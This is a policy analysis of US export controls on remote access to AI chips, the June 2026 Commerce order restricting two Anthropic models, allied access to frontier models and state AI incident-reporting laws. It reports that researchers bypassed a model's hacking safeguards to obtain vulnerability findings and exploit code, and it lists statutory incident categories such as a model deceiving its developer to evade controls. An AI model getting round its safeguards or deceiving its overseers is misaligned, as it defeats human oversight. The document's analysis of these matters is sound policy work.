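The threshold is lower than the 26.9 million TPP a year that a customer could have bought without a licence under the diffusion framework, which BIS abandoned. But a customer just under the new limit would still have a lot of computing power. Chips worth 12 million TPP perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Running continuously, they would need more than four years to reach 10^26 operations but only about five months to reach 10^25, the level above which the Treasury's current outbound rule bans American investment in a Chinese developer. A Chinese start-up could therefore train a model of that size on rented chips without anyone having to apply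 to BIS.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. Renting 800 H100s for a week crosses it, but renting 700 for a year does not, even though the year-long rental provides about 45 times as much computing.

### Splitting an order

An operator must add together the chips that a customer rents from it at linked data centres. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if a physical or digital network lets them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. If an operator runs sites in Osaka and Sydney as a single pool, it must therefore count a customer's 400 chips in Osaka and 400 in Sydney as 800, so the customer gains nothing by splitting the order.

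The result is different, or uncertain, for some other arrangements.

| H100s rented to Chinese-owned customers | Aggregate TPP | Is a licence needed to supply the data centre? |
|---|---|---|
| 700, in a data centre with 10,000 | 11.2 million | No |
| 800, in the same data centre | 12.8 million | Yes |
| 400 at each of two linked sites | 12.8 million together | Yes |
| 400 from each of two unconnected operators | 6.4 million each | Apparently not (inference) |
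| 400 to each of two unrelated customers at one site | 6.4 million each, or 12.8 million together | Unclear |
| 700, in a data centre with only 1,000 | 11.2 million | Yes, under an older control |

The older control, from 2023, requires a licence for chips exported "for" a restricted company. BIS now interprets "for" to cover a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Renting out 700 of 1,000 chips fails that test, though it passes the new one. An operator would need at least 1,400 H100s in the data centre to rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a licence.

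Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule leaves open whether an operator must add together what it provides to separate restricted customers. The plural "companies" in the rule gives some support to adding them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends keeping a running total for each customer group across linked sites. That would combine two subsidiaries of the same Chinese parent but count unrelated companies separately. An operator close to the limit would be safer combining all restricted customers.

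A Chinese company might also ask a partner in another country to sign the contract. BIS has tried to prevent this by counting computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. In the rule's preamble, BIS includes computing power provided to customers that train models for a restricted company, take part in the training or supply that company with models. Including suppliers of models covers a lot of ordinary business. If a Korean company rented 800 H100s to train a translation model and then licensed the model to a manufacturer in Shenzhen, the data centre could need a licence even though the manufacturer had never used the chips.

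The rule is weakest against a customer that rents from two unconnected operators. Each operator would know of the 400 chips it rents out, and the linked-sites test would not make it count the other's. BIS could combine the totals only if it saw both sets of records. If it discovered the arrangement, it could write to the suppliers and require a licence for further shipments.

### What sellers and data centres must ask

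Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre company in Japan. Japan is not on BIS's new country list, so whether the sale needs a licence depends on who will use the chips. The server maker must find out how the Japanese company checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. It must keep this information and be able to show it to BIS.

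A seller cannot avoid the rule by asking nothing, because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot answer, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A seller that could not resolve it would have to apply for a licence or give up the sale.

This gives the data centre a commercial reason to answer, since it must satisfy its supplier if it wants more chips. But the supplier wants to make the sale and may accept an answer with little detail. BIS expects "sufficient information", which leaves both sides to guess how much is enough. Both would probably do more if BIS published a standard questionnaire, and officials could compare the answers more easily.

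Some data centres may have good reasons for not disclosing their customers' owners. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that their contracts may not entitle them to ask, and privacy law may also prevent it. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) argues that European data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data BIS wants under a separate rule on the affiliates of listed companies. The same conflict could arise here, and an American supplier would be unable to distinguish a data centre obeying its own country's law from one that was hiding something.

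The licence test depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, while the seller's checks also cover indirect ownership and control. A Singapore company with a 30 per cent Chinese shareholder might not be a restricted company, but the checks should still reveal the shareholder. CFIUS would want to know about that shareholder if the Singapore company tried to invest in an American chip designer, but the seller's file does not go to CFIUS.

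When a seller ships chips without a licence, it must tell the buyer in writing that a later change in how the data centre uses them may require one. BIS treats such a change as a new transfer, even if the chips stay where they are. Before renting 800 H100s to a Chinese customer, for example, the Japanese company would need BIS's permission. A later buyer of the data centre would have the same duty.

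A Chinese company might design an advanced chip and pay a foreign factory to make it, so BIS has tightened the rules on chips whose designers it has not approved or authorised. Factories must check where the designer is and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Holland & Knight notes that companies based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised designers, and that those without approval must seek it or stop. It expects immediate disruption for these companies.

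### Existing customers and the February deadline

Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume". WilmerHale thinks BIS means the 12 million threshold, but also says BIS has not identified which prohibition these licences would lift. A data centre that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions".

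The deadline could give BIS its first broad picture of Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. How useful that picture is depends on who applies. A data centre that plans to buy more American chips has good reason to apply, while one that already has enough may wait to see whether BIS can find it.

The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content in online shops and on social media. A data centre may provide computing for these without a licence if the supplier files details with BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks carried out. Katten points out that the rule's preamble seems to contradict this by saying that operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days. Under the exception, suppliers must tell BIS who the Chinese customer is and how much computing it uses, without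 BIS having to ask. However, a company could still train a general model on chips it had described as running product recommendations, and BIS could not tell from the filing alone.

### Licences and monthly reports

The rule adds Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries to the licence list. Holland & Knight reports a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates as well, except for transactions involving only certain preapproved companies. When deciding applications for the first five countries, BIS considers American security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. Each application lets BIS ask questions that it could not previously ask before a sale to these countries.

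The monthly reports that exempt sales to American-owned companies in the five countries from a licence are due on the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review (2026), each report must include:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the detailed export classification, product name and product code
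- the TPP, the quantity and the date.

Suppose a supplier sends 1,000 B200s to an American cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia on 30 November. The supplier must report the sale by 1 December, which leaves almost no time to correct mistakes. BIS would learn that 36 million TPP had gone to Malaysia and which American company owned the buyer, but not necessarily who rented the chips afterwards. "Additional end users" might include a customer that had reserved most of the chips, since BIS describes a company using more than half of a data centre as its primary "remote end user". The term is less likely to include hundreds of smaller customers.

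The exemption covers only the licence for the destination. An American operator in Malaysia still has to count what it provides to restricted companies, and needs permission to exceed 12 million TPP.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collected information through licence conditions before November. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes the government imposing customer checks in individual cases and through agreements with other countries. The January policy on H200-class chips for China, set out in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), also requires checks against unauthorised remote access, certifications and a limit on volume. Such conditions can be more detailed than a general rule, but they give officials information only about the companies that apply.

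### What BIS ends up knowing

The November rule makes companies collect much more information than they send to the government. The division below between what they collect and what they report is partly inference, because BIS can ask a licence applicant for more information.

| Fact | Who has to find it out | Does BIS receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer of the chips and its ultimate parent | Seller | Yes, in a licence application or monthly report; otherwise on request |
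| The country of delivery, model and number of chips | Seller | Yes, in the same way |
| The data centre's customers and their owners | Data centre, with checks by the seller | On request or in a licence application |
| Computing power provided to restricted companies | Data centre | In a licence application or recommender filing |
| Whether a customer trains models for a restricted company | Data centre and seller, as far as they can | On request or in a licence application |
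| Rentals to restricted companies below 12 million TPP | Data centre, to check that it is below the limit | Not routinely |
| Where each chip is a year after delivery | No one, unless a licence requires it | No |
| The model's training compute, test results and abilities | No one | No |
| What foreign companies rent inside the United States | No one under this rule | No |

Sellers may ask whether a customer is training a model, but only to find out whom the work is for. They do not have to record how many operations the training run takes or whether the model can write malicious software. A record that a Chinese company rented 2,000 H100s therefore gives officials only an upper limit on what it could have trained with them. The company might have used the chips to train a frontier model, forecast the weather or handle thousands of customer-service conversations.

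The rule does not cover American data centres, because the chips in them have never left the country. It therefore does not restrict a Chinese company that rents 5,000 chips in Virginia. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, partly because hostile actors could use rented computers to train large AI models. With the November rule alone, BIS could know more about a Chinese customer in Jakarta than about the same customer in Virginia. Officials who want a full picture of Chinese access would also need something like the January proposal.

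### Megaspeed and the location of chips

The allegations about Megaspeed, the Singapore data centre company, show why different records are useful. If restricted chips did reach Chinese users through the company, they could have done it in two different ways.

If a Chinese business secretly controlled the buyer, BIS would have needed reliable ownership records. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the licence requirement for advanced chips has applied to companies with Chinese parents anywhere in the world since 2023, and that BIS confirmed this in May 2026. A seller that had traced the buyer's ownership would have known to apply for a licence. The new checks should make it harder for sellers to overlook a Chinese parent, although a determined buyer can still hide one behind nominees.

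Somebody might also have moved the chips to China after delivery. The sales records would still look normal, because the chips really had gone to Singapore. BIS would have needed to know where they were six months later. The monthly reports would not help, since they record each sale only once and identify chips by product code, which is the same for every chip of a given model. A list of serial numbers, together with occasional inspections, would be much more useful.

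Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two could reveal missing chips. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 10,000 of them running at that power would use 7 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. If a data centre had imported that many and used only 2 megawatts, most of the chips would be either idle or somewhere else, and inspectors would know to check that site.

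The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would go further by requiring advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. It would also make exporters tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. One possible way to verify location is to time a chip's replies to a trusted server. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip therefore cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be congested.

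Congress often passes measures of this kind in the annual defence bill. The bill enacted in December 2025 included the outbound investment statute but not the Chip Security Act. Even if Congress passed the Act, its location checks would address only smuggling. A chip could be in Singapore and pass every check while a company in Beijing used it remotely, so BIS would still need the customer records.

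### Whether export law reaches computing services

The customer records also have the least certain legal basis of any part of the system. BIS first advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, and it reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the export statute to technology that foreign adversaries use through cloud services. The House passed it by a large majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. Opponents of the November rule can reasonably ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had the power.

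BIS can reply that the rule regulates chips. A seller needs the licence to send hardware abroad, and governments have long restricted goods based on how the buyer will use them. This is a good argument when a seller knows, before shipping 5,000 H100s to Malaysia, that a Chinese company will use them.

The argument is weaker for chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought its H100s lawfully in 2024 and rents 800 of them to a Chinese company in 2027. The chips don't move, and the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. BIS would call this a transfer because the use has changed. But the only new event is a rental contract, and BIS said in 2009 that it did not regulate that kind of service.

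BIS has made its position harder to defend by claiming that part of the restriction is not new. It says the 2023 control always covered chips sent abroad to a data centre whose main remote user would be a restricted company, and that companies that broke the control should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these earlier deployments "contestable". Many companies had relied on the cloud advice, which BIS had not withdrawn.

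This dispute affects how much BIS will learn. A company that reports itself would give officials several years of customer records that they cannot easily get otherwise, but would weaken its own defence. A data centre applying for a licence before the February deadline has a similar problem if its records show that a Chinese company has used most of its chips since 2024. BIS would probably collect more records of past deals if it promised not to penalise companies that had followed its published advice and came forward by a fixed date. But some companies would then escape punishment for deals they had known to be doubtful.

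BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could revise it to settle some of these points. If a court rejected its authority over chips already installed abroad, the duty to check a data centre's customers before each new shipment might survive. Operators still buying American chips would then have to keep answering their suppliers' questions, while those that had finished buying could stop.

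## The June 2026 order restricting two Anthropic models

Five months before BIS issued its rule on remote computing, the Commerce Department treated remote use as an export. On 12 June 2026 it required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models. It withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic promised, among other things, to tell the US government about malicious activity. This is the closest precedent officials have for combining an export control on a model with a duty to report.

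### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It invites developers to give the US government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials had 60 days to design a classified process for deciding which models qualify. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* stresses that the US government gets its preview before anyone else, under a threshold that outsiders cannot read.

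A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block requests for potentially dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Glasswing had just grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

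Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and the company had about 90 minutes to comply. The letter did not stop Americans from using the models, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both off for everybody to make sure that it complied. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

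Lutnick eased the order in a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, and could let its own foreign employees use it. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and public access resumed the next day.

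The government also limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month, without issuing an order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees on 24 June that the government had asked the company to begin the model's release with a short list of trusted partners, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026). OpenAI agreed, gave the government the partners' names and called the arrangement a short-term step. Critics said the government was choosing "trusted" companies unfairly and in private, according to a Reuters article carried by TechCentral. For a few days, customers outside the approved groups could not use either company's newest model.

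### The government's reasons and the company's objection

The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified some software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how serious this was.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's account, which Rozenshtein (2026) relays in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. When Anthropic refused, he said, the government turned to export controls as a last resort. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the loss of trust, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls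 on latest AI models*. In his letter, Lutnick cited a more specific danger, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, as Reuters reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

A serious argument for acting quickly in such a case is that a government cannot call back a capability once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that a model gives attackers something new may act too late. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, considers this argument harder to dismiss than critics admit. Critics argue that a control should depend on what a model adds to the tools attackers already have. Otherwise, they say, almost every advanced model could be restricted, which would hurt American companies while adversaries used something else.

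Anthropic's objection was of this second kind. The company said that the bypass was narrow and had led to no known harm, and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. It argued that developers would have to stop releasing new models if officials applied the same standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

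Anthropic published test results when the controls ended. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also interrupts more harmless requests. Anthropic reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

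Anthropic ran the comparison itself and is also the source for CAISI's opinion, but the government has not published evidence that contradicts either. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. The comparison does not address the complaint that Anthropic refused to act when asked, and the public has little evidence on that point beyond the administration's account.

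Two other circumstances make the motive hard to judge. Anthropic had refused earlier in the year to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, so some observers suspected retaliation. The request to OpenAI, however, suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. If true, the report would fit the legal grounds for the order better than the bypass does.

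### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first was the provision for interim controls on emerging technologies, which also affects whether investors must file with CFIUS. An export control expert quoted by Reuters said Commerce had never used it before. In the letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires. The head of BIS later said that the letter to Anthropic did not need interagency review.

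The provision applies to technology, which export law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A drawing of a jet engine is technology because an engineer needs it to build the engine. It is harder to say what a general-purpose AI model is needed to build. Mayer Brown observes on Mondaq that Lutnick did not identify any such item. Commerce could have pointed to 4E091, but that code covered only weights and BIS was not enforcing it.

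The second ground was the rule on foreign military intelligence, which requires BIS to see an unacceptable risk of diversion to one of the listed countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* similarly notes that Commerce regularly sends is-informed letters to chip companies, but usually about particular customers.

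Commerce's best defence is that Chinese intelligence officers could open accounts from any country under false names, so a control limited to Chinese users would catch few of them. That would justify strict identity checks, but it does not explain why an allied government agency whose identity Anthropic already knew should need a licence.

Christakis attributes the order's distinction between Americans and foreigners to its reliance on export law. The administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users, but export law gives Commerce no obvious power over an American using an American model at home. Other statutes were no better suited to a full withdrawal. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad and exempt informational materials, while the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production. The United States had no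 law that allowed it to recall an AI model. Bills for mandatory testing would partly fill this gap.

### Whether a query is an export

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check code for mistakes. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might be controlling: the model's weights, its answer and the programmer's access to the model.

The weights are the easiest to classify as an export-controlled item, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect the company's foreign employees, perhaps including the researchers needed to repair the safeguards, but not the programmer in Toronto.

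The answer does go to Canada, and if it contained information needed to develop or use controlled hacking software, Commerce could reasonably call it technology and its transmission an export. But most answers contain no such information, and Lutnick restricted the models by name without mentioning particular types of answer.

Lutnick restricted access, which is the hardest of the three to fit into the rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. It adds that in 2016 BIS said theoretical or potential access is not a release. The programmer sees an answer but never the weights or source code. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

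Commerce might reply that users can copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, which helps the government's case. But distillation takes far more than one query, so the risk of it supports limits on heavy or suspicious use more than a ban on every foreign user. BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing also weakens Commerce's position.

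No court ruled on whether the order was lawful while it was in force. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gives a judge less reason to decide. The November chip rule does not resolve the question either, because its licence requirement applies to hardware, so another letter like the one to Anthropic would raise the same dispute. A company facing criminal penalties and a 90-minute deadline would probably comply before challenging the order, so Commerce can use the power effectively even if its legal basis is weak.

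### What Anthropic promised

According to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing its current and future models, and to inform the government of malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

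In its own, more detailed announcement that day, Anthropic said it would let government testers examine any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, before a broad release. It also promised to notify officials of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, give them its threat reports before publication, join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Spencer Fane notes that the terms agreed with Commerce remain undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the announcement covers all of them.

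The promise to report differs from the duty in California's SB 53 in several ways.

| | Anthropic's promise to Commerce | Incident reporting under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Commitment recorded in a letter | State statute |
| Who must report | Anthropic | Every developer the law covers |
| What they report | "Malicious activity", with no published definition | Incidents that the law defines |
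| Deadline | None published | Usually 15 days |
| Recipient | US government | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Consequence of failure | Commerce may restore the licence requirement | The attorney general may seek a civil penalty |

The promise works like a settlement. No transparency law requires these reports, and they are not a licence condition, because Anthropic no longer needs a licence. Under a CFIUS mitigation agreement, a company also accepts duties in return for permission, but Congress provided for those agreements and they are binding. Only Commerce can enforce the promise, and its one stated means is to restore a control of doubtful legality. Spencer Fane finds no criteria for restoring the control and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

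The penalty is also out of proportion to most breaches. Commerce would probably not take a model away from users worldwide because a report arrived three days late, so the penalty is a serious threat to Anthropic only for major failures. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticises the American system generally for lacking proportionate remedies, and the June terms have the same problem.

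They may also discourage frank reporting. If Anthropic reports that criminals have misused Fable 5, officials could treat the report as a change in circumstances and restrict the model again. A cautious company might therefore interpret "malicious activity" narrowly. Concealing misuse would also be risky, since breaking the promise is itself a ground for restoring the control. Commerce could reduce the incentive to underreport by stating that it would not reimpose the licence solely because of an incident that the company had reported promptly and was fixing.

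Only the US government is entitled to these reports. If Anthropic discovered that hackers had used Fable 5 against a hospital network in Australia, the published commitments would require it to inform the US government, but would not require Anthropic or US officials to inform the Australian government. The commitments do not appear to forbid informing Australia either, though after the June dispute Anthropic might want the Commerce Department's approval before sending another government details of how someone had defeated its safeguards.

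The reported letters give no reason for leaving allied governments out. This is most likely because nobody in the negotiations represented them. Commerce wanted assurances about American security, and Anthropic wanted its models available again. The order also treated allied governments as foreign persons, whose access Commerce was restricting. Christakis criticises Washington for imposing the control without consulting or even notifying its allies, so it is unsurprising that the terms for lifting it did not treat them as partners.

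### What allied governments lost

All users in allied countries, like those in the United States, lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days. It is less clear what happened to the security agencies and official testers that had special access.

Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI* reports that allied organisations, including Australian security agencies, had received access to a preview of Mythos only two weeks before the order, and that the agencies had not regained access to Mythos by early July. Anthropic said that the order affected none of its other models, so the agencies might have kept the older preview while losing Mythos 5. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, said only that it was working with American and other partners on the implications of frontier AI.

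Accounts conflict on whether ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Mythos. LeoDex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* reports that the agency still had no access in early June and met Anthropic on 18 June to discuss it. SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access* reports that it gained access 11 days before the order and then lost it. Both sources are secondary, and no source establishes which is right.

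The sources also do not show whether the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lost access to the models in June. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the wording of Lutnick's letter covered it as a foreign body. It still worked with American officials in some form, since it published a joint assessment of a Chinese model with CAISI on 23 July.

The second letter widened the gap in access between Americans and allies. From 26 June, French engineers could use Mythos 5 if they worked for an approved American company, but not if they worked for France's cybersecurity agency. When Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its international partners' access to Mythos 5. Axios describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted" by the loss of access, but does not identify an attack that an allied agency failed to stop.

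AISI's best-documented loss of access came later and did not involve a licence. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this had not happened before with an Anthropic model. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, the White House's cyber office reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold further models from foreign testers until American officials had examined the models.

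The administration restored AISI's access in October after a British minister lobbied for it, according to a Telegraph report relayed in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Butcher attributes the loss of Mythos 5.1 to a White House order, whereas ITPro had earlier reported that Anthropic declined to submit it. In either case, a request and a few conversations were enough to withdraw and restore access, without any formal decision that the British government could have challenged.

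### Woodward and Rogoyski on allied dependence

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two academics at the University of Surrey, argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that this is a lasting problem, because access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and another government can now take it away. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Nearly every other country reaches the best models over the internet, through foreign companies that must obey their own governments.

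They conclude from the June order that officials can withdraw a model without notice, usually leaving the customer with no remedy. The order had no published criteria and at first no exemption for allies. They also expect other administrations to use the same power against other companies. Attackers can still use open-weight models or deceive a commercial one, so an allied country could lose a tool for defending itself while its enemies kept tools of similar strength.

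Open-weight models could serve as a fallback, because nobody can switch off a copy that a government already holds. Woodward and Rogoyski use the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to estimate how good this fallback was in July. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The test measured attacking ability with the American models' safeguards off, so it is only a rough guide to how well a defender would do. The results suggest that an ally would lose a good deal of capability by falling back, though far from all of it.

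Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most countries keep copies of open-weight models, with enough computing power to run them, rather than train frontier models of their own, which would cost billions. They also recommend negotiating assurances of the kind governments already seek for energy and defence supplies, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies. They compare AI with satellite navigation. Europe, though allied with the United States, built its own system, Galileo, because Washington could deny GPS service in a crisis.

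One objection is that the June order was an aberration, since access partly returned within weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have tried it, though they admit to generalising from one case. The September requests, which came after they wrote, support their claim, although the government did not use export law again. The October reversal fits their view that access depends on diplomacy. It also shows that an influential ally may recover access quickly, which would be less comforting to a smaller country. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) makes the related complaint that volatile American policy undermines global safety and governance.

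Christakis rejects the popular European view that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, because Americans lost access to the models too. That reasoning is persuasive for the first two weeks, but the exemption of 26 June did favour American organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski's argument also doesn't depend on hostile intent.

Advance consultation is the hardest of the proposals to reconcile with an emergency control. If Commerce believed that a foreign intelligence service was using a model, it would not want to discuss its plans with a dozen governments first. An exemption for allies would be easier to fit into an emergency order. Commerce took two weeks to produce a list of organisations that could use Mythos 5 without a licence. It could agree a similar list of allied cyber agencies and testers in advance, with named users and security conditions, and attach it to any future order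 from the first day.

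## Which frontier AI disclosures would help export and investment officials

The terms that ended the June restrictions require one company to report malicious activity to the US government. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written reporting duties for frontier developers in general. Most of these reports go to offices with no role in export control or investment review, and the American laws leave out some of the facts that export and investment officials would most want. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's model weights, the developer would have to file an incident report with California only if the theft led to a death or an injury.

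### What three states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. It also counts affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million threshold for large developers, which have extra duties. The law mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

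Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and publish a safety framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and protect unreleased weights from theft. Every three months, they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally.

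Developers must report four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

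Developers usually have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short, but it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four kinds of incident but shortens the deadline to 72 hours after the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, while California wrote SB 53 to apply beyond its borders, according to the Future of Privacy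 Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline, and developers must report to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk is almost identical to the other two definitions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The main new requirement is a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer follows its own framework. The audits begin in 2028 and also examine the developer's internal controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

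| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
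| List of owners | No | Yes | Developers must register |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

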